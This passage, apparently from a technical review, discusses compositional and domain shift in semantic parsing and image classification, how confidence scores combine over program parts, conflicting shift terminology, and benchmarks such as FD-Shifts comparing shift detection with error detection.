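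The method of Keysers and colleagues requires the rules behind each example, which aren't available for questions written by people. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (Shaw, Chang and colleagues, 2020) therefore defines atoms and compounds from the output program alone. In a program about geography, "longest" and "river" are atoms and "longest(river)" is a compound. The method starts from a random split and swaps examples between training and test until every atom occurs at least once in training. It then makes further swaps that raise compound divergence while keeping every atom in training. This ensures that each part of a test program occurs in training, but it may occur rarely, and the words a person used for it may not occur there at all.

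### Six parts at 0.97

A model that writes a program produces it piece by piece and gives each piece a probability based on the input and the pieces so far. Multiplying these probabilities gives the model's confidence in the whole program. If a program has six pieces and the model gives each a probability of 0.97, its confidence in the program is 0.97^6, or about 0.83.

The multiplication is correct if each 0.97 is the true chance that a part is right given that the earlier parts are right. That may well hold for familiar arrangements. But suppose the model attaches the last part of a new arrangement to the wrong place 60% of the time, while its probabilities stay the same. The last part is then right with probability 0.4 · 0.97 = 0.388, and the whole query with probability 0.97^5 · 0.388 = 0.33. The model's confidence would remain 0.83 even if it got the arrangement wrong every time.

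Scoring only the parts would make the model's overconfidence look much less serious. Given correct earlier parts, the model gets 87% of parts right on average with a confidence of 0.97, a gap of 10 percentage points. The gap for whole queries is 50 points.

The most common error that Keysers and colleagues found on one MCD split was leaving out a clause, which suggests another way for the product to fail. When asked which film producer's spouse "executive produced and edited" certain films, the best network left out "executive produced". An omitted part has no probability of its own, so the omission can lower the product only if the model assigns lower probability to what it wrote instead.

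The product also depends on the query's length. At 0.97 per part, a query with three parts gets 0.91 and one with twelve gets 0.69, so a long familiar query can look less certain than a short new one. If the new combinations in a test are also longer, the product may seem to detect novelty when it mostly reflects length. Taking the mean or the minimum over the parts avoids this problem, but the three methods react differently to one doubtful part. If five parts have 0.97 and one has 0.5, the mean is 0.89, the minimum 0.50 and the product 0.43.

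### Detecting new combinations on SCAN and CFQ

In practice, a model's probabilities are often lower for new combinations. Lukovnikov, Däubener and Fischer (2021), in *Detecting Compositionally Out-of-Distribution Examples in Semantic Parsing*, tested whether the drop is large enough to identify these combinations. They trained transformers and GRUs (an older kind of recurrent network) from scratch on 90% of each training set. They used the remaining 10% as familiar test inputs and the original test set as shifted ones.

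The main scores were the summed negative log-likelihood, which is the negative log of the product of the probabilities, and the average entropy per output step, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next pieces. The table uses the summed score. AUROC here is the chance that a random shifted input gets a more uncertain score than a random familiar one, so it measures how well the score detects shift, not errors. The mixed ensemble averages three transformers and three GRUs.

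| Split | Accuracy on shifted inputs, transformer / GRU | AUROC, one transformer | AUROC, one GRU | AUROC, mixed ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, new uses of "jump" | 0.4% / 0.2% | 0.995 | 0.859 | 0.999 |
| SCAN, new uses of "turn left" | 90.0% / 62.8% | 0.825 | 0.816 | 0.960 |
| SCAN, longer outputs | 0.0% / 12.1% | 0.884 | 0.977 | 0.983 |
| SCAN, MCD | 1.7% / 20.9% | 0.915 | 0.912 | 0.995 |
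| CFQ, MCD | 17.0% / 9.4% | 0.915 | 0.919 | 0.959 |

Single models detected shifted inputs well, and the mixed ensemble detected them very well. On SCAN's MCD splits, catching 90% of the shifted inputs meant also flagging 29% of the familiar ones with a single transformer, compared with 0.4% with the ensemble. Combining the two kinds of network probably helped because they did well on different splits.

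These results do not show that the confidence was calibrated. An AUROC of 0.915 is compatible with typical confidences of 0.99 on familiar inputs and 0.90 on shifted ones, but 0.90 would be far too high on SCAN's MCD splits, where the transformer got 1.7% of the shifted inputs right. On the "turn left" split, by contrast, a user who rejected everything the ensemble flagged as shifted would reject many correct answers.

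On some of the splits, a detector could also score well without recognizing new combinations. In the "jump" split, "jump" occurs in training only as a one-word command, and every shifted input contains it in a longer command, so a detector could simply react to an unusual word. Lukovnikov and colleagues tested a related concern, that the transformer had learned to expect "jump" only in the first position. When they added training examples with "jump" in other positions, the share of familiar inputs flagged at 90% detection rose to 4.6%, still far below the GRU's.

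On the length split, summing uncertainty over the output makes longer outputs score as more uncertain. Length does not fully explain the GRU's result, because the GRU also did well with average entropy, which doesn't grow with length (an AUROC of 0.936). The transformer's AUROC fell from 0.884 to 0.798 with average entropy. The MCD splits provide the best evidence because their atoms are matched, though their lengths are not. These results all come from small networks on generated language, and Shaw and colleagues found that success on SCAN is a poor predictor of success on questions written by people.

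### Confidence in parts and in whole programs

In *Calibrated Interpretation*, Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme (2022) studied calibration in semantic parsing. They used two datasets of requests to a digital assistant and two of database questions, and compared models trained on each dataset with models given only five examples in the prompt. For individual program tokens (words and symbols), they gave the model the correct program up to that point and compared its confidence in the next token with its accuracy. For whole programs, they let the model write the program itself and used either the minimum or the mean of its token confidences as its confidence in the whole program.

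| Model, assistant requests (SMCalFlow) | ECE for whole programs, minimum | ECE for whole programs, mean |
|---|---|---|
| MISO (built for parsing) | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| BART-large | 6.2 | 16.9 |
| T5-large | 8.3 | 18.0 |

(ECE is in percentage points.) Programs contain many easy tokens, such as brackets, so a mean over tokens hides the one decision the model was unsure about. The minimum was much better for two of the models and about equal for the third.

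Most models trained on the assistant data were fairly well calibrated at the token level, but the same kinds of model were badly overconfident on database questions. The database datasets are 14 to 18 times smaller. To test whether size explained the difference, Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme retrained a small T5 model on 7,794 assistant requests, the number available in Spider, one of the database datasets. Its token-level expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 1.3 to 2.4, still well below the 7.6 on Spider, so size was not the main cause.

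They also measured how unfamiliar each question's wording was, using a small language model trained on the same questions. On the assistant data, accuracy and confidence both fell as the wording became less familiar. On Spider, accuracy fell slightly and confidence rose. For T5-large, calibration error was about twice as high for the most complex queries as for the easy ones. This looks like what new combinations would cause, but neither measure isolates them. Unfamiliar wording can come from new words, and a complex query can be hard even when its structure is common in training. Separating these effects would require a compositional split.

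Exact-match scoring can also count correct queries as wrong. For example, a query that checks x < 5 before x > 0 fails if the reference query checks them in the other order, even though both do the same thing. When Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme ran the queries and compared the results instead, T5-base was still overconfident, but much less so. New combinations may allow more than one valid way to write the answer, so exact matching could make the model look more overconfident on them than it is.

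Two papers on graph parsing examine confidence in parts of an output. A graph parser turns a sentence into a network of concepts (nodes) joined by relations (edges). The model writes this network as text, so its probabilities apply to the text rather than to individual nodes or edges. For example, if one version of the graph has probability 0.6, another has 0.3, and both contain the edge that makes Nolan the director, then that edge has a probability of at least 0.9. *On Compositional Uncertainty Quantification for Seq2seq Graph Parsing* (2023) gives a general way to convert text probabilities into node and edge probabilities, and introduces Compositional Expected Calibration Error to measure how well calibrated they are.

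*Neural-Symbolic Inference for Robust Autoregressive Graph Parsing via Compositional Uncertainty Quantification* (Lin, Liu and Shang, 2022) uses node and edge confidence to combine a neural parser with a rule-based one. Neural parsers are better on average, but rule-based parsers do better on rare and unfamiliar constructions, so it helps to know which parts of a graph the neural parser is unsure of. The test data come from different kinds of text, so the experiment tests domain shift. "Compositional uncertainty" in both titles means uncertainty about the parts of an output and doesn't imply that the test contained new combinations of those parts.

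### Large language models

*Learning to Substitute Components for Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes large language models as still lacking adequate compositional generalisation. It proposes creating extra training examples by swapping parts between existing ones, which makes some new combinations familiar. Its assessment is based on earlier models, so it may not hold for the latest ones.

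Recent calibration studies tend to test models on new datasets rather than on new combinations of familiar parts. In *CALIBER*, models trained on mathematics stated their confidence on science and general-knowledge questions, and the smaller model's confidence in correct answers was on average 5 points higher after reasoning than before. A second confidence estimate, made after reasoning, could be useful for new combinations, because the model has by then worked through how the parts fit together. *CALIBER* does not test this, because it did not control which combinations the models had already encountered.

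The main difficulty with large language models is controlling which combinations they have seen. Their training text is vast and often secret, so a tester usually can't confirm that a combination is new. The tester can instead invent words or rules and teach them in the prompt or by further training, for instance by showing "dax" and "sing twice" and then asking for "dax twice". This controls the combinations of the invented parts, though the model may have seen the general pattern "[verb] twice" many times.

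### Building the test

Before looking at any confidence scores, the tester should list the parts of each test item and check that every part occurs in the training data. Requiring several occurrences is better than requiring one, because if a word appears only once in training, the model's uncertainty can come from the word itself rather than from the new combination. The tester should also report the atom and compound divergences, which measure how much the distributions of parts and of their combinations differ between training and test data.

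Testers should compare the new combinations with familiar ones of equal length and difficulty. A tester who can train models can best do this by choosing two sets of combinations, A and B, and training one model without A and another without B, on the same amount of data. The tester then evaluates both models on both sets. Each item is new to one model and familiar to the other, so differences in length and difficulty between the sets cancel out when the results are averaged. A tester who can't retrain the model has to match the items by length, number of parts and some outside measure of difficulty, such as how often people get them right.

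Testers need to score confidence for both whole outputs and their parts, separately on new and familiar combinations. For whole outputs, they can report accuracy, ECE, the Brier score and failure AUROC, combining the parts' confidences by product, by minimum and in any other way a user might choose. For parts, they can measure calibration both when the model is given the correct preceding parts and when it relies on its own, since an early mistake can make every later part wrong. Omitted parts should count as errors in the whole output even though they have no confidence scores. If the parts are well calibrated but the whole outputs are not, the problem probably lies in how the model joins the parts or in what it leaves out.

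As with domains, the number of new combinations matters more than the number of items, and confidence intervals should reflect that. Keysers and colleagues made at least three splits for each level of compound divergence, because many splits have the same divergence and some may be much harder for a model than others.

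## Why do researchers classify the same data as different kinds of shift?

Compositional and domain shift describe how someone built or collected the test data, while covariate, concept and full shift describe which part of the joint distribution changed. Researchers who use both kinds of term match them up in different ways.

COGS is a set of generated English sentences paired with formal representations of their meaning. Its test sentences combine familiar words and structures in new ways, and Hupkes and colleagues classify it as covariate shift. By contrast, *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (Somov and Tutubalina, 2025) classifies both compositional and domain shift as full shift. The paper studies models that turn questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Its example of covariate shift is EHRSQL, a set of questions about hospital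 records whose test set includes some that the database cannot answer.

Jaeger and colleagues use "covariate shift" for any change after which the correct label is still one of the training categories, as with the tissue images from different hospitals in CAMELYON-17. They use "new-class shift" when no training category fits, which would include unanswerable questions. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) also separates new classes from covariate shift, but defines new classes as a change in p(y\|x), which it calls semantic or concept shift.

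| What is new in the test data | Who calls it covariate shift | Who calls it something else |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of familiar parts | Hupkes and colleagues | Somov and Tutubalina: full shift |
| The domain, with the same task | Hupkes and colleagues, Jaeger and colleagues, Tamang and colleagues | Somov and Tutubalina: full shift |
| Inputs that no training answer fits | Somov and Tutubalina | Jaeger and colleagues: new-class shift; Tamang and colleagues: semantic shift |

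Hupkes and colleagues acknowledge that a new domain can change p(y|x), but by default they classify a change of domain as covariate shift if the task stays the same. This default partly explains their finding that the vast majority of generalisation studies in language processing examine covariate shift.

Jaeger and colleagues point out that even a single term, "subpopulation shift", can have two meanings. In WILDS, a collection of datasets with real-world shifts, it means a change in how often each group occurs. In BREEDS, a set of image tests, it means that the test data contain subtypes that were missing from training, such as a new breed of a familiar animal. Importance weighting can correct for the changed frequencies but not for the missing subtypes.

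Most of these disagreements come from four choices that papers often leave unstated: whether p(y|x) means the true labelling rule or only what the training data determine, what x includes, which answers are allowed, and which data count as the training distribution.

### The true rule or what the training data determine

Hupkes and colleagues say that p(y|x) describes the task. A COGS sentence has the same meaning whether or not it appears in the training set, so on this reading only p(x) has changed. But p_tr(y|x) can also mean the distribution of y given x that the training distribution determines. In that case, p_tr(y|x) is undetermined for a sentence that has probability zero in training, as it is for the cartoons of cats.

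Hupkes and colleagues seem to use both readings. They write that a full shift, such as translating between a new pair of languages, doesn't have to give the same input a different label. If inputs found in both distributions keep their labels, the two conditionals can differ only at inputs found in only one distribution. By that standard, COGS could be a full shift too.

The same question applies to Somov and Tutubalina's compositional tests. They use PAUQ, a corrected version of the SPIDER benchmark, and keep the same databases in training and testing, so the rule that links a question to its query, p(y|x), is the same in both. The test queries have structures that are missing from training, which is a change in p(y). A change in p(x) alone can produce this, since p_te(y) = Σ_x p(y|x) p_te(x).

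These tests could still change p(y|x) in another way, because Somov and Tutubalina split the data by the output: one split by the template of the SQL query and the other by its length. Let s(y) be 1 if queries like y go into the training set and 0 if they go into the test set. Then

p_tr(y|x) = p(y|x) s(y) / Σ_y′ p(y′|x) s(y′)

If each question has exactly one correct query, that query has probability 1 whether the question is in the training set or the test set. But suppose half of the people who write queries would answer a certain question with a nested query and half with a join, and only nested queries go into the training set. For this question, the nested query then has probability 1 in training and 0 in testing, so splitting the data by output has created a full shift. The shift disappears if all queries that return the right result count as the same answer. Somov and Tutubalina score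 queries by their results, so this effect is a weak reason for calling their compositional tests full shift.

### Measuring concept shift when the inputs differ

If p(y|x) is undetermined outside the support of the source (training) data, then so is any measure that averages over inputs there. With two classes, the usual measure of concept shift is the average of |f_S(x) − f_T(x)| over the inputs of one domain, where f_S(x) and f_T(x) are the probabilities of class 1 in the source and the target. Suppose that f_T(x) is 0 or 1 for every target input, that 30% of these inputs lie outside the source support, and that f_S and f_T agree on the other 70%. The average over the target can then be anything from 0 to 0.3, depending on the values a researcher chooses for f_S outside the source support.

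*NICO++* (Zhang, He et al., 2022) used a measure of this form to compare image datasets. It trained one model on source images and another on target images, used them in place of f_S and f_T, and measured how much they disagreed. For PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, the concept shift was 0.43 using the domain with less disagreement and 0.54 using the domain with more.

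People would give a sketch of a dog and a photograph of a dog the same label, so the true labelling rule hardly changes between domains in PACS. Most of the measured concept shift is probably mistakes that each model makes on pictures from the other model's domain. Measured concept shift was only 0.15 and 0.19 in Zhang and colleagues' own dataset, NICO++, which they attribute to more consistent labelling across domains. But its images are all real-world photographs, and its domains are settings such as grass or water, so the models may simply have extrapolated better.

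Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, avoid undefined values by comparing the conditionals at two different inputs. They first define a "point" shift, the difference between p_S(y|x) and p_T(y|x) at a single x, which exists only where x lies in both supports. They then define a "pair" shift between a source input x_S and a target input x_T:

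S_pair(x_S, x_T) = W₁( p_S(y|x_S), p_T(y|x_T) )

W₁ is the optimal-transport distance between the two distributions. For two classes numbered 0 and 1, it is the difference between their probabilities of class 1. Both conditionals are defined because each is evaluated at an input from its own domain.

Their measure of concept shift is the average of S_pair over pairs chosen by optimal transport, which tends to match inputs that lie close together. A small added penalty spreads each input's match over several partners, which makes the best matching unique and so gives the measure a single value. Chen and Xia's 2026 paper keeps this definition but calls it γ\*-concept shift. The two papers make largely the same argument, so they are not independent support for it.

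The new measure is well defined, but it no longer shows whether the rule has changed. Suppose that class 1 has probability x/2 at every x in both domains, and that inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the source and between 1 and 2 in the target. Target inputs are on average 1 higher than their source partners, so the measure gives a concept shift of 0.5 even though the rule is the same in both domains.

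The measure can also be above zero when the supports are identical. Suppose class 1 has probability 0.9 for inputs of type A and 0.7 for type B, and the mix changes from half A and half B to 10% A and 90% B. This is pure covariate shift by the usual definition, but at least 40% of the inputs must be paired with an input of the other type, so the measure is 0.4 · 0.2 = 0.08 even with no added penalty.

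Chen and Xia designed the measure for a bound on the target error of a model h:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + L_h L′_ℓ · (covariate shift) + L_ℓ · (concept shift)

The covariate shift term is the average distance between paired inputs, plus the penalty. L_h is the fastest rate at which the model's prediction changes with its input, and L_ℓ and L′_ℓ are the fastest rates at which the loss changes with the label and the prediction, respectively. Anyone with labelled samples from both domains can estimate the two shift terms. However, the bound can be very loose. In the x/2 example, a model that has learned the rule exactly has a mean absolute error of 1/3 in both domains, but the bound is 4/3.

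In one experiment, the researchers trained a small network on 60 enzyme families to predict a transition temperature for mutated enzymes, then tested it on 120 other families. The bound stayed close to the actual test error, and they concluded that concept shift between families had made generalisation so hard in a public contest on these data.

That conclusion needs some caution. Chen and Xia's estimate of concept shift compares the single observed labels of paired examples, so noise in the labels inflates it. If every label were a fair coin flip in both domains, the true value would be 0 but the estimate would be about 0.5. They prove that the unpredictability of the labels limits this inflation, but they don't report how large it was for the enzymes. The model also received only 20 features per example. If these leave out a property of a family that affects its temperature, adding that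 property might turn part of the concept shift into covariate shift.

### What counts as the input

For PACS, Chen and Xia took x to be the 2,048 numbers a network computes before its last layer, instead of the picture itself. These numbers change during training, so the measured shift can change too, even though the pictures and labels stay the same.

Database questions show more exactly how the choice of x matters. A schema is the list of a database's tables and columns. Suppose a user asks for the names of all customers. In database A, the correct query is `SELECT name FROM customers`, and in database B it is `SELECT full_name FROM clients`. With q for the question and S for the schema, the law of total probability gives

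p(y|q) = Σ_S p(y|q,S) p(S|q)

Suppose that this question comes with database A 80% of the time in training and 20% of the time in testing, and with database B otherwise. Call the correct query for database A y_A. Its probability given the question and schema is 1 for A and 0 for B, so

training: p(y_A|q) = 1 · 0.8 + 0 · 0.2 = 0.8

testing: p(y_A|q) = 1 · 0.2 + 0 · 0.8 = 0.2

The conditional distribution p(y|x) has changed if x is the question q alone, but not if x also includes the schema S. In the second case, the change is in p(S|q), which is part of the input distribution because p(q,S) = p(q) p(S|q).

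In Somov and Tutubalina's domain-shift test, no database appears in both training and testing. For the customer question, p(y_A|q) would fall from 1 in training to 0 in testing. Adding the schema to x removes this change in the conditional, but every test input then contains a schema that does not appear in training, so the test inputs fall outside the support of the training distribution.

Somov and Tutubalina use x in two ways. When they set up the problem, x is the question alone, so testing on new databases is full shift. When they describe their fine-tuned models, x is the question together with the database schema. With this second meaning of x, the same test is covariate shift if p(y|x) is taken to be the true rule relating inputs to outputs.

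The conditional distribution can change even when the input includes the schema. "Recent patients" might mean patients from the last 30 days at one hospital and the last 90 at another. If neither the question nor the schema specifies this convention, identical inputs need different queries.

Hupkes and colleagues describe adding information to the input as a standard way to handle changes in p(y|x). For example, a tag that names the product turns "it doesn't run" into two different inputs, a complaint about software and praise for mascara. The result is a covariate shift, or possibly no shift if both tags occur in training and testing. An instruction in a prompt can distinguish tasks in the same way, since the same sentence may need the answer "negative" when the task is to judge sentiment and "positive" when it is to detect toxic language. But a tag only helps a model that has learned what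 it implies, and a model trained only on software reviews has no labelled examples with the tag "mascara".

Almost any shift becomes a covariate shift if x includes enough context, such as the hospital, the annotator or the date. For tests of uncertainty, it therefore makes most sense to define x as exactly what the model receives. Suppose a model receives the question without the schema, and databases A and B are equally likely. The best confidence for either query is then 0.5. A tester who includes the schema in x would call that confidence too low, even though the model's input doesn't show which database is in use.

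### Which answers are allowed

The probabilities in p(y|x) have to add up to 1. For an unanswerable question in EHRSQL, no SQL query is correct. If only SQL queries are allowed as answers, there is no distribution of correct answers, so it makes no sense to say that the distribution has stayed the same.

If "no answer" is also allowed, the true rule gives it probability 1 for such a question, in both training and testing. Only p(x) has changed, so Somov and Tutubalina's term, covariate shift, is right. Jaeger and colleagues' term, new-class shift, is also right if training contained only questions paired with queries, because "no answer" was then never a training answer. The two terms are compatible because a class can be missing from the training answers even when the rule stays the same.

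Tamang and colleagues' term depends on a different reading of p(y|x). They give the example of a cat and dog classifier that encounters a fox. The correct label for a photograph of a fox would have been "fox" during training too, so the true p(y|x) is unchanged. It changes only if the training version of p(y|x) has to divide its probability between "cat" and "dog".

The kind of shift also depends on how specific the labels are. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes, grouped into broader categories. Jaeger and colleagues left one class per category out of training and had the model predict only the category. The correct category was still available for the left-out classes, so they treat this as a kind of covariate shift. They also left 40% of the classes in a set of wildlife photographs out of training, and they treat the missing animals as new-class shift because no available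 label fits them. If the CIFAR-100 model had to predict the exact class, its left-out pictures would be new-class shift as well.

The same problem arises for outputs with several parts. In a compositional test, the correct query may never have appeared in training, even though all its symbols did. Such a query is a new class if the available answers are the complete queries seen in training, but not if they are all the queries that can be built from symbols seen in training.

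This choice affects the scores. Suppose that 30% of the test questions are unanswerable and a model can output only SQL. Its accuracy cannot exceed 70%, so it can be calibrated only if its mean confidence is at most 0.7. If abstaining counts as an answer, accuracy can reach 100%. The tester then has to specify whether high confidence means that the query is right or that the decision to answer or abstain is right. For an unanswerable question, a good confidence score is low in the first sense and high in the second.

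### Which training distribution counts

All these definitions compare the test data with p_tr, but for a modern language model p_tr could refer to more than one distribution. Developers first pretrain the model on a large body of general text. They may then fine-tune it on examples of a particular task, and users can put further examples in the prompt. Hupkes and colleagues therefore classify each experiment's shift by the two stages it falls between, such as fine-tuning and testing or pretraining and testing.

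The same test item can represent different kinds of shift relative to different stages of training. For example, a combination of words that never occurs in the fine-tuning data lies outside that data's support, but if it occurs in one of every million pretraining documents, only its frequency has changed relative to pretraining.

The outputs also differ between stages. In pretraining, y is usually the next word of a text, while in a later task it may be a database query. Even if the task remains next-word prediction, Hupkes and colleagues note, a change in p(x) leads directly to a change in p(y|x). For example, "the patient was" has different likely continuations in medical notes and in novels.

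Somov and Tutubalina's comparison of models involves several reference distributions. They fine-tuned T5 and Llama 3 but gave GPT-4 relevant questions and queries in its prompt. A test database can therefore be new relative to T5's fine-tuning data, but for GPT-4 it can be new only relative to the examples in the prompt. The database may also have appeared in any of these models' pretraining data. SPIDER dates from 2018, well before GPT-4, so GPT-4's training text may have included parts of it.

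The examples in a prompt are hard to treat as a training distribution. With five examples, the support is only five points, so nearly every test question falls outside it. Hupkes and colleagues treat prompting as a case with no training set between pretraining and testing. The prompt can also count as part of the input x, since the model receives it together with the question. Under that definition, an instruction to decline unanswerable questions changes x but not the training distribution p_tr.

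Pretraining matters for image models too. BREEDS uses ImageNet images. One of the models that Jaeger and colleagues tested on it was pretrained on ImageNet, so the subtypes left out of the BREEDS training set were probably not new to that model.

Hupkes and colleagues reviewed 619 experiments from 449 papers. They labelled an experiment "assumed shift" if its authors claimed to test generalisation without examining how the test data related to the training data. The share of such experiments had grown over the preceding years, and most of them tested pretrained models directly. If a model's pretraining data is secret, a tester can still measure the shift relative to the fine-tuning data and state that the relation to the pretraining data is unknown. Hupkes and colleagues provide a form, the evaluation card, for recording the shift at each stage separately.

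### The four choices applied to five test sets

Stating these choices would resolve most of the disagreement over names. It would not make p(y|x) easier to learn outside the training support, so a paper should also report whether the test inputs lie within that support. In the table, "undetermined" means that the training data do not determine p(y|x) for the new inputs.

| Test set | True rule or training data | What x includes | Allowed answers | Training distribution |
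|---|---|---|---|---|
| COGS: new combinations of words and structures | The rule is unchanged, so this is covariate shift. By the training data, undetermined. | The sentence is the whole input. | With outputs built from familiar symbols, no new classes. With only outputs seen whole in training, new-class shift. | New relative to the COGS training set. Pretraining text may contain the combinations. |
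| PAUQ, cross-database split: new databases | Given the schema, the rule is unchanged. By the training data, undetermined. | Question alone: full shift. Question and schema: covariate shift. | Every question has a correct query. | New relative to fine-tuning. The databases may have occurred in pretraining. |
| EHRSQL: unanswerable questions | The rule is unchanged if "no answer" is allowed. By the training data, undetermined. | Without the schema, the input may not show whether a question is answerable. | SQL only: no correct answer exists. With "no answer": covariate shift, and new-class shift if training had no such cases. | "No answer" may be new relative to fine-tuning, but a prompt can introduce it. |
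| BREEDS: new subtypes of known categories | The rule is unchanged, so this is covariate shift. By the training data, undetermined. | The picture is the whole input. | Broad categories: covariate shift. Names of subtypes: new-class shift. | New relative to the BREEDS training set, but probably not to ImageNet pretraining. |
| CAMELYON-17: tissue images from a new hospital | The rule is unchanged if hospitals label alike. By the training data, undetermined where the images look different. | Image alone: full shift if hospitals label differently. Image and hospital: covariate shift. | The same labels apply at every hospital, so no new classes. | One hospital is new relative to fine-tuning. Relative to pretraining on everyday photographs, all the hospitals are. |

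## Does detecting a shifted input amount to detecting an error?

A shift detector flags inputs that differ from the training data, and an error detector flags answers that are probably wrong. Researchers often use one task to judge scores meant for the other. For example, *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Out-of-Distribution Detection* notes that researchers often assess epistemic uncertainty by how well a score detects shifted inputs, and aleatoric uncertainty by how well it detects errors on familiar ones. But a model can be right about a shifted input and wrong about a familiar one, so detecting a shifted input does not amount to detecting an error.

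| Input and answer | Number | Should a shift detector flag it? | Should an error detector flag it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, right | 45 | No | No |
| Familiar, wrong | 5 | No | Yes |
| Shifted, right | 40 | Yes | No |
| Shifted, wrong | 10 | Yes | Yes |

If a model makes 15 errors on 100 inputs, and 10 of those errors are among the 50 shifted inputs, a perfect shift detector catches 10 of the 15 errors but also flags 40 right answers. The failure AUROC of a binary detector is the average of the share of wrong answers it flags and the share of right answers it leaves unflagged. Here that is ½ · (10/15 + 45/85) ≈ 0.60, not far above the chance level of 0.5.

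Suppose an error detector flags 12 of the 15 errors and 8 of the right answers, four from each half. Its AUROC is 0.85 for detecting errors but only 0.54 for detecting shift, so it would look almost useless on the usual test of shift detectors. If a human takes over the flagged inputs, the model gets 3 of the remaining 80 wrong, compared with 5 of the remaining 50 when the perfect shift detector does the flagging.

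How well a shift detector finds errors depends on how much more often the model errs on shifted inputs than on unshifted ones. On a test set that is half shifted, a perfect shift detector would have a failure AUROC of 0.5 if the model were equally accurate on both halves, and 0.95 if the shifted inputs all belonged to new classes, so that every answer to them was wrong.

### Three criticisms of the usual tests

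Jaeger and colleagues argued in 2022 that research on catching a classifier's errors had split into misclassification detection, shift detection, selective classification and uncertainty quantification, each with its own metrics and baselines. As a result, researchers had rarely compared methods for the same task. Some of the metrics can't be applied to every method. Negative log-likelihood, for example, can only score class probabilities, so it can't assess a method that measures distance from the training data.

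They also objected that the tests covered few causes of error. Studies of error detection mostly used data like the training data, and studies of shift detection used only images of new classes. Hardly anyone tested confidence scores on blurred pictures, images from a new hospital or unseen breeds of a familiar animal, although researchers had built many such datasets to test accuracy.

A basic criticism of papers on shift detection is that they usually give error detection as their purpose but test something else. Suppose a classifier that tells apes from bears meets a breed of ape that was missing from its training data. Anyone can check whether the classifier called it a bear, even if they disagree about whether the picture is an outlier. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) adds that shift-detection tests typically reward a method for accepting familiar inputs and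 rejecting new classes, and leave out shifted inputs that still belong to a known class. It also reports that shift-detection methods are poorly suited to detecting errors.

### The FD-Shifts benchmark

To compare methods from all four fields, Jaeger and colleagues built a benchmark called FD-Shifts. They trained classifiers on six image collections: house numbers (SVHN), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, wildlife photographs (iWildCam), tissue images (CAMELYON-17) and BREEDS. They then tested them on familiar images and on several kinds of shifted ones:

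- 15 types of corruption at five levels each
- images from new sources or of new subtypes, for which a known label is still correct
- new classes close to the training classes, such as animals left out of the wildlife set
- images from an unrelated dataset, such as house numbers shown to a classifier of objects.

The simplest confidence score is the highest class probability, or softmax score. Other methods use the entropy of the class probabilities, or average predictions over many passes with dropout. The maximum logit is the highest class score before conversion to probabilities. ConfidNet trains an additional network to estimate the probability of the true class, and DeepGamblers lets the classifier assign some probability to abstaining during training. DeVries and Taylor's method also learns a confidence score during training. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's internal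 representation lies from the centres of the training classes, allowing for the spread of the data.

The main metric was AURC, the error rate among answered inputs, averaged over all levels of coverage. The table gives selected values, multiplied by 1,000, for convolutional networks (CNN) and for a vision transformer (ViT) pretrained on ImageNet. Lower values are better, and scores are comparable only within the same type of network.

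| Test images | Softmax, CNN | Maximum logit, CNN | ConfidNet, CNN | Softmax, ViT | Mahalanobis, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife, familiar | 62.3 | 90.2 | 143 | 86.1 | 188 |
| CIFAR-100, familiar | 70.2 | 87.6 | 72.7 | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 289 | 312 | 290 | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| BREEDS, new subtypes | 175 | 188 | 176 | 105 | 159 |
| Tissue, new hospital | 143 | 143 | 132 | 62.5 | 95.1 |
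| Wildlife, new classes | 217 | 240 | 214 | 267 | 360 |
| CIFAR-100 → Tiny ImageNet | 321 | 270 | 285 | 255 | 222 |
| House numbers → CIFAR-10 | 55.1 | 52.2 | 55.4 | 52.7 | 48.8 |

The softmax score, with or without dropout, was the best or nearly the best on familiar images and on shifts that preserve the label. The scores from shift detection did best mainly when the images came from another dataset, though not always. For instance, when a ViT trained on CIFAR-100 was tested on images of house numbers, the Mahalanobis distance scored 470 and softmax 456.

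The Mahalanobis distance performs poorly on label-preserving shifts, and differences in accuracy do not explain why. When Jaeger and colleagues tested on CIFAR-100 subtypes left out of training, accuracy was 79.9% with either score, but the failure AUROC was 0.818 for softmax and only 0.576 for the distance. A likely reason is that distance from the training data does not distinguish harmless shifts from harmful ones, a point Slavutsky and Blei raise.

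The Mahalanobis distance's lead over softmax on unrelated datasets is larger than it appears in the last row. Even a perfect ranking of answers leaves some errors at high coverage, so its AURC is (1 − a) + a · ln a, where a is the accuracy. At that test's 71% accuracy, this is 47 on the table's scale, so the Mahalanobis distance was about 2 points from perfect and softmax about 6.

In the benchmark, Jaeger and colleagues also found a numerical problem that may have made softmax look worse in earlier comparisons. A very confident network can have a class probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1, so the most confident answers can no longer be ranked against each other. At the standard 32-bit precision, this rounding affected 82% of the ViT's predictions on CIFAR-10 and lowered the failure AUROC from 0.949 to 0.859. They avoided the problem by using 64-bit numbers.

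The results give little support to the practice of linking shift detection with epistemic uncertainty. Among the dropout scores, mutual information is supposed to measure epistemic uncertainty, and expected entropy is supposed to measure aleatoric uncertainty. Expected entropy generally did better on familiar images, as the theory predicts, but mutual information had no such advantage on shifted images.

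These classifiers date from 2022 or earlier, so the ranking of the methods may differ for newer models. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection*, for example, reports an AURC more than 5% better than the previous best method on CIFAR-100. But the four cases apply to any model that is sometimes wrong on familiar inputs and sometimes right on shifted ones.

### Leaving out errors on familiar inputs

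Jaeger and colleagues treated new-class shift differently from the other shifts. The standard shift-detection test labels every familiar image as one to keep, even if the classifier gets it wrong, so a confidence score does better on the test if it is high for those errors. Penalising high confidence on these errors would fix this, but the result would then mix detection of these errors with detection of new classes. They instead removed the misclassified familiar images from the new-class tests, so these tests measure only how well a score separates correctly classified images from images of new classes.

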